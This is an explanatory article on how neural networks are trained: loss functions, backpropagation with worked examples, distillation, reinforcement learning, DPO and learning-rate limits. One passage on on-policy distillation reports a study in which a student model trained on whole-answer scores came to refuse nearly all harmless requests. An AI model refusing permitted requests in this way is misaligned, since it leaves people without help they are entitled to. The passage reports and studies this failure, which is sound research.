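# How neural networks are trained by reducing the gap between target and output, and what this reveals about what they learn

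## What does it mean for a network's output to miss its target?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, into an output, often a probability for each possible answer. Designers choose the structure of the calculation, but training sets the values of the weights, which start out small and random. A training program compares the network's output on an example with a target, the desired output for that example, and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Repeating this step many times produces the networks that recognise speech, label images and write text. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a leading language network had about 100 million weights in 2014, and today's large language models have hundreds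 of billions.

### From input to output

A network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. In the notation of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the total input to unit j is

xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ

where yᵢ is the output of unit i and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j. One extra input always equals 1, and its weight, the bias, shifts the whole sum up or down. The unit then passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice in the 1980s was the S-shaped logistic curve, yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1 has a sum of 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and an output of about 0.62. If the first weight rises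 from 2 to 3, the output rises to about 0.82.

A network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, each later layer works on the outputs of earlier layers, and the last layer produces the network's output. The units in between are called hidden units. Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

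A single unit is limited in what it can compute. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, count 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two on/off inputs, of which one unit with a threshold can compute 14. It cannot compute whether the two inputs are equal. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a larger example, detecting mirror symmetry in a row of six on/off inputs. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so adding up evidence input by input fails. A network with two hidden units learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows.

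### The gap and the loss

Networks that choose among several answers usually compute one raw score per answer first. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a question has three possible answers and the logits are 1.946, 0.693 and 0. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose also that the second answer is correct. The target is then (0, 1, 0), and the gap, output minus target, is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The output is too high by 0.7 on the first answer, too low by 0.8 on the second and slightly too high on the third. (Some engineers subtract the other way round, which only flips the signs.)

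A gap is a list of numbers for one example. To compare one setting of the weights with another, training needs a single score, the loss. One widely used formula is the squared error,

Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ)²

where tᵢ is the target for answer i. Here it comes to 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14. The usual choice for probabilities is the cross-entropy,

−Σᵢ tᵢ ln pᵢ

The target is zero everywhere except at the correct answer, so only one term survives, and the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61.

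The two formulas penalise different things. When there is a single correct answer, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives that answer. An output of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) therefore also has a cross-entropy of 1.61, although its squared error is lower, at 0.96. The formulas differ most on confident mistakes. If the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.001 and nearly all the rest goes to one wrong answer, the squared error rises to about 2, its maximum, while the cross-entropy rises to 6.91 and can grow without limit.

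With finite logits, softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so an output can approach the target (0, 1, 0) but never reach it. The logistic function has the same property. What counts as hitting the target is therefore partly the designer's decision. In one experiment, for example, Rumelhart and colleagues handled this by counting the error as zero once a unit that should be on exceeded 0.8 and a unit that should be off fell below 0.2.

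Training lowers the average loss over all the training examples. The loss on any particular example may rise while the average falls.

### Where targets come from

The most familiar targets come from people. An annotator labels a photograph as a cat, and the target is 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. Training treats every label as correct, so a wrong label pushes the output towards the wrong answer as strongly as a correct label would push it towards the right one.

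A language model's targets come from the text itself. The model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the target is the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, and nearly every position in every document yields an example. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this process as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor on a very large body of data. The two are equivalent because, by a result from information theory, an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so better prediction means a shorter encoding of the text. A token with probability 0.2 takes 2.32 bits, which is the loss of 1.61 in different units.

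The target can also be the output of another model, a method called distillation. The loss formula becomes −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ, where q is the other model's list of probabilities. If q is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the output is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gap is (0.6, −0.6, 0) and the loss is 1.55. Such a target carries more information than a bare label because it also includes the other model's probability for each wrong answer.

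Reinforcement learning has no target output. The network produces an output, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a move in a game, and receives only a score, which measures how good that output was without showing which output would have been better. Frank Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, distinguished between experiments that "force" the desired response on each trial and those that wait for the machine to respond, then apply positive or negative reinforcement. One common method treats the network's own output as a provisional target. The update makes that output more probable if its score beat the average of comparable attempts, and less probable if it fell short. The word "gap" fits this case only loosely, but the case is important. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training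 for language models, after next-token prediction, and the stage that teaches them to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

### Why the loss on text cannot reach zero

In the distillation example, an output that matched q exactly would have zero gap but still a loss of 0.64, because the target spreads probability over several answers. Next-token prediction also has a minimum loss above zero, though the reason is less obvious.

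Consider the opening "She put the kettle on the", and suppose that in ordinary English "stove" follows half the time, "hob" 30% of the time and "fire" 20% of the time. Nothing in the opening settles which it will be. The best possible output is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its average loss is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

A more confident output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has a lower loss, 0.22, when "stove" comes next, but its loss is 2.30 the other half of the time, for an average of 1.26. The lowest average loss any output can reach is 1.03, which is called the irreducible loss. Even at this minimum, the gap on each single example is not zero. When "stove" comes next, for instance, it is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but over many examples the gaps cancel.

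The floor exists because text gives only one continuation at a time and probabilities must add up to 1. Tasks with several right answers do not always have such a floor. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to complete facts about two family trees, in which a boy named Colin has two aunts. Each person had a separate output unit that could switch on independently, so the target marked both aunts as correct.

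Researchers often quote the loss on text as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.03 gives a perplexity of 2.8, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 2.8 tokens. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German trade-press article, OpenAI measured a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for its older model GPT-3.5 on the company's internal source code. If the logarithm is the natural one, that is a perplexity of about 2.7. We can't tell from this number alone how much of the 0.99 a better model could remove, because nobody knows the true probabilities for real text or code, which were given in the kettle example.

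### The training loop and held-out data

Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the network's output on an example, or on a small batch of examples.
2. Measure the gap between output and target, and from it the loss.
3. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In networks with hidden layers, a procedure named backpropagation finds that direction.
4. Repeat with the next examples.

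In 1960 a person could carry out the whole loop by hand on Adaline, a machine the size of a lunch pail described in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960). It had a single unit, 16 switches for setting a pattern on a four-by-four grid, and 17 adjustable weights, including the bias. The operator set a pattern and its desired output, read the error on a meter, and turned each of the 17 knobs just far enough to remove one seventeenth of the error. Because all the inputs were +1 or −1, equal turns in the right directions brought the error exactly to zero. Adjusting for the next pattern changed the weights again, so when the operator returned to the first pattern, its error would be small but not necessarily zero. The loop therefore has to be repeated many times. In one test, Widrow and Hoff trained the machine on six patterns, two versions each of the letters T, G and F, with target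 meter readings of +60, 0 and −60. After every adjustment they measured all six errors and plotted the sum of their squares, an early example of a training-loss curve.

A falling curve like this covers only the examples in the training set. Ren describes the aim as a low average loss over everything that the source of the data might produce. That average cannot be computed, so training lowers the average over a finite sample instead. The two averages can differ. Most long passages occur only once in a collection of text, each with a single continuation, so a network with enough weights could memorise those continuations and push its training loss well below the irreducible loss for new text. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on this held-out data.

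In a theoretical analysis, Rosenblatt considered an extreme case in which a perceptron is shown 1,000 patterns of random dots, half of them arbitrarily assigned to each of two responses. When it is shown the same patterns again, it can do better than chance. On new random patterns, its probability of responding correctly is exactly one half, because there was no rule to learn. If the patterns are squares and circles instead, performance on old and new patterns approaches the same limit. The family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues also had real structure to learn. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it completed the other four correctly, though four facts is a small test.

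### Early history

Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was a model of a nervous system. In its simplest version, a unit that was active during training gained a fixed amount of strength, regardless of how far the response had missed. The Widrow–Hoff rule made the correction proportional to the error. Widrow and Lehr date it to 1960, the same year as the error-correcting form of the perceptron rule. Both rules needed a desired output for every unit they adjusted, and hidden units have none, because the task does not specify what they should compute. *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu's history of the subject, describes how Rosenblatt tried in 1962 to invent error signals for hidden units using rules of thumb. Widrow's group also tried for years to train two layers at once, and failed. Their units jumped from one output to the other, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no measurable effect.

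Several people arrived independently at the solution, backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, had the central idea in 1970 while trying to estimate how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Griewank (2012) recounts in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that Linnainmaa put it in a master's thesis, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients. Paul Werbos came to it while working on how to build systems that learn to act. He recalled in a Mind Matters interview, *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), that he presented the method to his Harvard thesis committee in 1972. It appeared in his 1974 dissertation, which, according to Widrow and Lehr, remained almost unknown. David Parker rediscovered the method in 1982, and Liu dates David Rumelhart's rediscovery to the same year. The 1986 paper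 by Rumelhart and colleagues made it widely known. It replaced the abrupt jump with a smooth curve and showed that hidden units learned to represent features nobody had specified, such as a family member's generation.

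## How does the gap tell each weight which way to move?

In a smooth network, a tiny change in one weight produces a tiny change in the loss. The change in the loss divided by the change in the weight is a rate, and training needs one such rate for every weight. For a weight w, the rate is

∂L/∂w = the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [L(w + ε) − L(w)] / ε

while every other weight stays fixed. The gradient is the full list of these rates. A positive rate means that the loss rises when the weight rises, so training lowers the weight. A negative rate means that training should raise it. The simplest rule for using the gradient, gradient descent, changes all the weights at once:

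new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the whole update.

### A network with four weights

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units, one output unit and no biases. Its hidden units use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights from the input to the hidden units are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.25. The weights from the hidden units to the output are v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1. For an input of 2, the calculation runs

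h₁ = ReLU(0.5 × 2) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(0.25 × 2) = 0.5

y = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

If the target t is 1.5, the gap is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. We define the loss as ½(y − t)², which here equals 0.5. We include the ½ for convenience because it cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square, so the loss changes with the output at a rate of y − t, which is the gap.

The chain rule of calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If B changes at one rate with respect to A, and C changes at another with respect to B, then C changes with respect to A at the product of the two rates. The weight v₁ multiplies an activity of 1, so raising v₁ by ε raises the output by ε. The loss changes at a rate of −1 with respect to the output, so ∂L/∂v₁ = −1 × 1 = −1. The weight v₂ multiplies an activity of 0.5, so ∂L/∂v₂ = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.

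The chains for the hidden weights are longer. Raising w₁ by ε raises the sum entering the first hidden unit by 2ε, because the input is 2. The ReLU passes this on unchanged, v₁ multiplies it by 1, and the gap multiplies it by −1, for a rate of −2. The chain for w₂ runs through v₂, which is −1, so its rate is 2 × 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +2. This rate is positive because the output is too low and the second hidden unit subtracts from it, so lowering w₂ narrows the gap.

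With a learning rate of 0.05, the update is as follows.

| Weight | Before | Signal from the gap | Activity carried | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.05 |
| v₂ | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.975 |
| w₁ | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0.6 |
| w₂ | 0.25 | +1 | 2 | +2 | 0.15 |

Each gradient in the table is the signal arriving from the gap multiplied by the activity that the weight carried in the forward pass. For v₁ and v₂, the signal is the gap itself. For w₁ and w₂, it is the gap after passing back through v₁ or v₂ and the ReLU.

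### Backpropagation in larger networks

The same pattern holds in a network of any size. As before, let xⱼ be the sum entering unit j, yⱼ its output and wⱼᵢ the weight from unit i to unit j. Let f be the nonlinearity and f′ its slope. Backpropagation also computes δⱼ for each unit, the rate at which the loss changes with xⱼ.

- For an output unit with its own nonlinearity, δⱼ = (∂L/∂yⱼ) · f′(xⱼ).
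- For a hidden unit, δᵢ = f′(xᵢ) · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ, where the sum runs over the units that receive its output.
- For a weight, ∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · yᵢ. For a bias, the rate is δⱼ alone, because its input is always 1.

The formula for hidden units also comes from the chain rule. A change in xᵢ alters yᵢ at the rate f′(xᵢ). The change in yᵢ alters xⱼ, the sum entering each later unit j, at the rate wⱼᵢ, and each xⱼ alters the loss at the rate δⱼ. The effects through the different later units add up. The formula for weights follows because xⱼ contains the term wⱼᵢyᵢ, which changes with the weight at the rate yᵢ.

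A program therefore runs the network forwards and stores every activity. It then computes δ for the output units, followed by each earlier layer in turn. For a batch of examples, it averages the gradients.

*How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes the gradient for a weight as a sum over all paths from that weight to the loss. Each path contributes the product of the rates of change along it. There can be far too many paths to compute one by one. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, a weight entering the first hidden layer has 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, paths to a single output unit. Backpropagation gets the same sum without listing them, because δⱼ already combines all the paths from unit j to the loss.

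Hidden units still have no targets, which is why the rules of 1960 could not train them. But each hidden unit now has a δ, which gives the direction in which a small change in the unit's input would lower the loss and how strongly the loss would respond.

Because the gradient is a product, it is zero when either factor is zero. Suppose w₂ had been −0.25. The second hidden unit would then have received −0.5 and output 0. The gradient for v₂ would be zero because v₂ multiplies that output, and the gradient for w₂ would be zero because the ReLU is flat below 0. Neither weight would change on this example, however large the gap. Logistic units have a milder version of the problem. At output y, their slope is y(1 − y), which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 when y is 0.99, so the weights leading into a nearly saturated unit change slowly.

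### Predicted and actual falls in the loss

After the update, the four-weight network's hidden activities are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. Its output is

y = 1.05 × 1.2 − 0.975 × 0.3 = 0.9675

and its loss is about 0.142. One update has removed almost half of the gap and more than two thirds of the loss.

The gradient predicts a larger fall. Moving a weight with rate g by −ηg should lower the loss by about ηg², and over the four weights this adds up to

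0.05 × (1 + 0.25 + 4 + 4) = 0.4625

The actual fall is 0.358, which is less than predicted for two reasons. First, the weights moved by finite amounts, and as a weight moves, the gap shrinks and the rate shrinks with it. If each weight had moved alone, the four falls would therefore have been a little below their predictions, at 0.049, 0.012, 0.18 and 0.18, a total of 0.421. Second, the weights moved together. Each narrowed the same gap, so each had less effect than it would have had alone.

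Smaller steps make the prediction more accurate. With a learning rate of 0.005, the predicted fall is 0.0463 and the actual fall is 0.0452. Making the learning rate ten times smaller has made the prediction error about a hundred times smaller. Ren derives that, for networks in general, the part of the change not captured by the gradient is proportional to the square of the learning rate, provided the network's rates stay within bounds. He argues that this part is negligible over one or a few small updates but accepts that it can matter over a long training run.

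### What one component of the gradient means

The +2 for w₂ means that if w₂ alone rises by a very small amount, the loss on this example rises by twice that amount. This number depends on the other weights' current values. If v₂ were 0.5 instead of −1, the output would be 1.25, the gap would be −0.25 and the component for w₂ would be −0.25. Training would then raise w₂, even though w₂ itself had not changed.

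The size of a weight's component does not show how much of the gap changing that weight could close. The components for w₁ and w₂ are equally large. Raising w₁ alone from 0.5 to 1 would bring the output to 1.5, but lowering w₂ alone could never bring it above 1, because the second hidden unit stops subtracting once its activity reaches 0. Raising v₁ alone from 1 to 2 would also close the gap, and so would raising v₂ alone from −1 to 1, although v₂ has the smallest component of the four.

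Gradient descent moves every weight slightly, in proportion to how fast the loss changes with that weight. The gradient does not identify a faulty weight, because many different changes would correct this output. How much each weight's move contributed to the resulting fall in the loss is a separate and harder question.

### The cost of computing a gradient

Nudging each weight gives the same numbers without calculus. If we raise w₂ from 0.25 to 0.251 and run the network again, the output falls to 0.498 and the loss rises to 0.502002, so the rate is 0.002002 / 0.001, or about 2. Doing this for every weight takes one run per weight plus one with the original weights, or five runs for the small network. Neural Networks and Deep Learning describes a network with a million weights, which would need a million and one runs for each training example. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one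 backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass because both consist mainly of multiplications by the same weights.

This advantage grows with the network. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for computing exact derivatives with programs, reports that finding a gradient takes at most six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. The limit on this ratio does not depend on the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the "cheap gradient principle". For a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, nudging would take hundreds of billions of runs per update, while backpropagation would still take about as much computation as a few runs.

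By the survey's estimates, the computation needed for the backward method grows with the number of outputs to differentiate, while the computation for the forward method, which follows the effect of one input at a time, grows with the number of inputs. Training has a single loss value and a vast number of weights, so working backwards from the loss takes much less computation.

The gradient for a weight includes the activity that the weight carried, so the program must keep that activity in memory until the backward pass uses it. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) lists storing these intermediate results among the reasons why the backward method is more computationally demanding than a single forward-mode pass. In the worst case, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. Programs can save memory by discarding some activities and recomputing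 them later, but this takes extra time.

### From softmax to output minus target

For a network with a softmax output and the cross-entropy loss, the rate at each logit turns out to be very simple. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Putting this into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the targets add up to 1, gives

L = −Σᵢ tᵢ ln pᵢ = ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) − Σᵢ tᵢ zᵢ

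Now raise one logit, zₖ, slightly. The term ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) grows at the rate e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The term Σᵢ tᵢ zᵢ grows at the rate tₖ. Therefore

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ

The gradient at the logits is the gap, the output minus the target. For the earlier output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with the second answer correct, it is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Training pushes the second logit up and the other two down, and backpropagation uses these three numbers to compute the gradient for each weight. The three numbers add up to zero because the output and the target each add up to 1. None of them can exceed 1 in size, even though the loss can grow without limit.

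### How the signal differs between training methods

Other training methods put a different list of numbers at the logits, but everything further back works in the same way. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) uses this to compare several forms of distillation. The rates connecting the weights to the logits depend only on the network, so any difference between the methods must appear at the logits.

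The table below shows the results of applying five methods to the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Training lowers a logit if its number is positive and raises it if the number is negative.

| Method | Information supplied | Signal at the logits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Target t | 2pₖ[(pₖ − tₖ) − Σᵢ pᵢ(pᵢ − tᵢ)] | (0.504, −0.456, −0.048) |
| Cross-entropy | Target t | p − t | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
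| Distillation | Another model's probabilities q = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | p − q | (0.6, −0.6, 0) |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | A score for the answer c that the network chose | A(p − c) | (0.06, −0.04, −0.02) if it chose the first answer and A = −0.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | A preferred answer c⁺ and a rejected answer c⁻ | β(1 − a)[(p − c⁺) − (p − c⁻)] | (0.5, −0.5, 0) if the second answer is preferred to the first, at the start of training with β = 1 |

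In the last two rows, c, c⁺ and c⁻ are lists with a 1 at the answer in question and 0 elsewhere.

The squared-error signal starts from the same gap as cross-entropy, but the gap then passes back through softmax, which multiplies each entry by the probability of that answer. As a result, training in the example raises the third logit, even though the third answer is wrong and already slightly too probable. Raising it takes more probability from the overconfident first answer than from the correct second one. Ren's shorter formula, 2pₖ(1 − pₖ)(pₖ − tₖ), includes only the effect of each logit on its own probability, and it gives the wrong sign for the third logit here.

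The larger problem with squared error is that the network would correct its worst mistakes, the confident ones, most slowly. Suppose the output is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) and the second answer is correct. Cross-entropy gives the correct logit a signal of −0.999, close to the strongest possible. Squared error gives it about −0.004, which is 250 times weaker, because the probability of the correct answer, 0.001, multiplies the whole signal. This is a strong practical reason for pairing softmax with cross-entropy.

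In distillation, the model that supplies the target probabilities is the teacher, and the network in training is the student. The third entry in the table is zero because the student and teacher already give that answer the same probability. Training can also work without the full list of probabilities. If a program repeatedly draws answers from the teacher and treats each one as an ordinary label, the average of the labels is q, so the average signal is again p − q. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) accordingly describes supervised fine-tuning on text that a teacher wrote as distillation from sampled tokens. Sampling avoids computing the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but it makes the signal on each example noisier.

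### What a score leaves out

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, Σ pᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the score of answer i. Differentiating this average through softmax shows that the program can follow its gradient by sampling answers from the network's output and using the signal A(p − c) for each one. The advantage, A, is the score minus a baseline such as the average score. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average signal, and it usually makes individual signals less noisy.

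In this formula the network's own answer c is the provisional target, and A may be negative. Suppose again that only the second of the three answers is correct, so it scores 1 and the others score 0. The average score is 0.2. If the network draws the first answer, its advantage is −0.2 and the signal is (0.06, −0.04, −0.02). Training then lowers the wrong first logit but raises both the correct second logit and the wrong third one, because the score shows only that the first answer did worse than average.

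Over many draws, the signal averages (0.14, −0.16, 0.02), found by weighting the signals for the three possible draws by their probabilities. This is exactly 0.2 times the cross-entropy signal. The same holds for any output when a single answer is correct: the average policy-gradient signal equals p − t multiplied by the probability that the network already gives the correct answer. On average, a score therefore pushes in the same direction as a target, but weakly when success is rare. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, the average signal is a thousand times weaker than a target's, and about 999 draws in 1,000 give a wrong answer.

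Language models have a further difficulty, because an answer may contain thousands of tokens and receive only one score. Ren describes the case of answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems or pieces of code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. A checker gives each a score of 1 or 0, and the advantage is

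A = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct answers each get an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones each get −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight wrong, every score equals the average, so the group provides no signal. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, apart from an adjustment that limits how far one batch can move the model.

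A wrong solution may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, and training then makes all ten less likely. Ren reports finding, with Wenlong Deng and others, harmful penalties of this kind on the correct parts of incorrect answers. When they weakened the penalty on tokens their analysis marked as harmful, average results on mathematics tests improved for several Qwen2.5 models.

Despite these losses, scores have an advantage over targets because nobody has to know or write the best answer in advance. According to Ren, DeepSeek substantially improved the reasoning of its R1 model with GRPO, using only feedback on whether answers were correct. When answers are easier to check than to write, this weak signal may be the only one available.

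### A preference between two answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a different kind of information. Someone has compared two answers to the same prompt and marked one as better. The training signal consists of a push towards the preferred answer, p − c⁺, and a push away from the rejected one, −(p − c⁻). The same factor, β(1 − a), scales both. Here β is a positive constant, and

a = σ( β ln[p(c⁺)/p_ref(c⁺)] − β ln[p(c⁻)/p_ref(c⁻)] )

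where σ is the logistic function and p_ref is the output of a fixed reference model, typically a copy of the network from before the preference training. At the start the two models agree, so a = 0.5. Suppose that β is 1 and that training has since multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by ten. Then a is 10/11, and the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. Pairs that the network already separates well have less influence on later updates.

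If both answers are single tokens following the same prompt, p cancels, leaving only a push from the rejected answer to the preferred one, so the third entry in the table is zero. In longer answers, p cancels only up to and including the first word that differs. Suppose the preferred answer is "use a saw" and the rejected one is "use an axe". At the first word, the two pushes cancel. At the second, the signal raises "a" and lowers "an". After that, the network is predicting continuations of two different texts, so the pushes apply in separate places. At the last word of the rejected answer, the signal lowers "axe" without specifying a replacement. Where the lost probability goes depends on the network, and the result can be undesirable.

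The loss also depends only on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed, not on how probable either answer is. It can therefore fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the factor 1 − a often shrinks too little to prevent useless pushes on rejected answers that are already improbable. They multiply the push away from the rejected answer by a second factor, which approaches zero as that answer becomes less probable. In tests on a 72-billion-weight model for images and text, their full method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. The method also changes an earlier stage of training, but in their comparisons of its parts, most of the gain came from the second factor.

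### A teacher for every token

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to combine the detail of a target with training on the network's own answers. Ordinary distillation trains a student network on text that a teacher network wrote. But when the student is used, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations the teacher's examples didn't cover. In on-policy distillation, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, the student writes the answer, and the teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that text. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 lists of target probabilities, whereas a checker would give one score.

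The technique needs no checker. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), for example, applies it to continuations of ordinary text, with no outcome rewards. It is also in commercial use. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) cites KAT-Coder-V2, a programming model whose developers used the technique to merge five specialised models into one.

In practice, many programs use only part of what the teacher could supply. Moving and storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position is expensive, as *DIAL-OPD* (2026) points out. The most common version therefore looks up only the teacher's probability for the token that the student actually wrote. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the resulting advantage as

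A = ln q(token) − ln p(token)

In the running example, the advantage is ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 if the student wrote the first answer and ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 if it wrote the second. The program then uses the policy-gradient signal A(p − c). This version gives each token its own score, instead of one score for the whole answer, but it doesn't give each token a target, and a single draw still gives no information about the alternatives. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between scores and targets, and adds a target that also covers other candidate tokens. *Beyond Passive Imitation* also looks beyond the drawn token, comparing the teacher and the student on the student's 16 most probable tokens.

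Strauss and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a student model learns from one score per answer or from a signal at each token. They trained a small Qwen3 model, with a larger one as its teacher, on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. In one version, the score was the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the whole answer to the student's. In the others, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. The student trained on whole-answer scores came to refuse nearly all of them, while the students trained token by token moved towards the teacher's rate.

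Strauss and colleagues attribute the failure to whole-answer scores, which mix a token's own merit with the effect of everything that follows it. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once one has begun, the student and the teacher largely agree on the rest. Helpful answers are longer and more varied, so there is more room for disagreement, which lowers their score. The opening of a refusal therefore scores well even where the teacher would rarely choose it. Whole-answer scores can occasionally help the student reach a correct answer sooner, as they showed on an arithmetic task, if the opening on which the two models agree most also leads to that answer.

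The choice of loss matters even when the student sees the teacher's full list of probabilities. The distillation signal p − q comes from the forward KL divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), a measure of mismatch that differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant. Much on-policy distillation instead uses the reverse KL divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), whose signal at logit k is

pₖ[ln(pₖ/qₖ) − KL]

where KL is the divergence itself. As with squared error, the student's own probability multiplies the signal. If the student gives the second answer a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the forward version sends −0.799 to that logit. With the rest of the student's probability almost entirely on the first answer, the reverse version sends about −0.009.

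Strauss and colleagues prove that this can make learning much slower. As a token's initial probability p shrinks, the time the forward version needs to raise it grows at most in proportion to ln(1/p), while the time the reverse version needs grows much faster, roughly as a power of 1/p. Their proof assumes that training can adjust the logits directly, which isn't true of real networks, but the forward version was also faster in an experiment. They taught a student model to use programming interfaces published after its release, so the correct names were initially improbable. The student quickly came to name the right interface as often as its teacher with the forward version, but improved far more slowly with the reverse version. On tasks where the student was already fairly competent, the reverse version did as well or better, especially when the teacher was much more capable than the student.

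## How large should each adjustment be, and why does the error sometimes rise?

In the four-weight network, one update with a learning rate of 0.05 cut the loss from 0.5 to 0.142. A rate of 0.1 would have cut it to about 0.0015. With a rate of 0.5, the output would have jumped from 0.5 to 4.5, three times the target, and the loss would have risen ninefold. The gradient is reliable only over small steps, which limits how large the learning rate can be.

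### The limit on the learning rate

The simplest case is a single weight whose loss is the curve

L = ½Sx²

where x is the weight's distance from its best value and S is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope at x is Sx, so one update gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every update multiplies x by the same number. The table shows what happens when S is 5 and x starts at 1.

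| Learning rate | Multiplier | x after one, two and three updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

At a learning rate of 0.3, the weight overshoots on every step but still converges. At 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the loss grows without limit. The boundary is a learning rate of 2/S, here 0.4, where the multiplier is −1.

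With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction in which the weights move together. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient for each weight changes as any weight moves. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. That direction limits the learning rate for all the others. If the curvature is 5 in one direction and 0.05 in another, the rate must stay below 0.4. At a rate of 0.3, each update covers only 1.5% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, so covering 90% of that distance takes about 150 updates.

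Real losses have a curvature that varies from place to place, but a version of the limit still holds exactly. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, write the result of one update of gradient descent as

change in loss = −η(1 − ηD/2)‖g‖²

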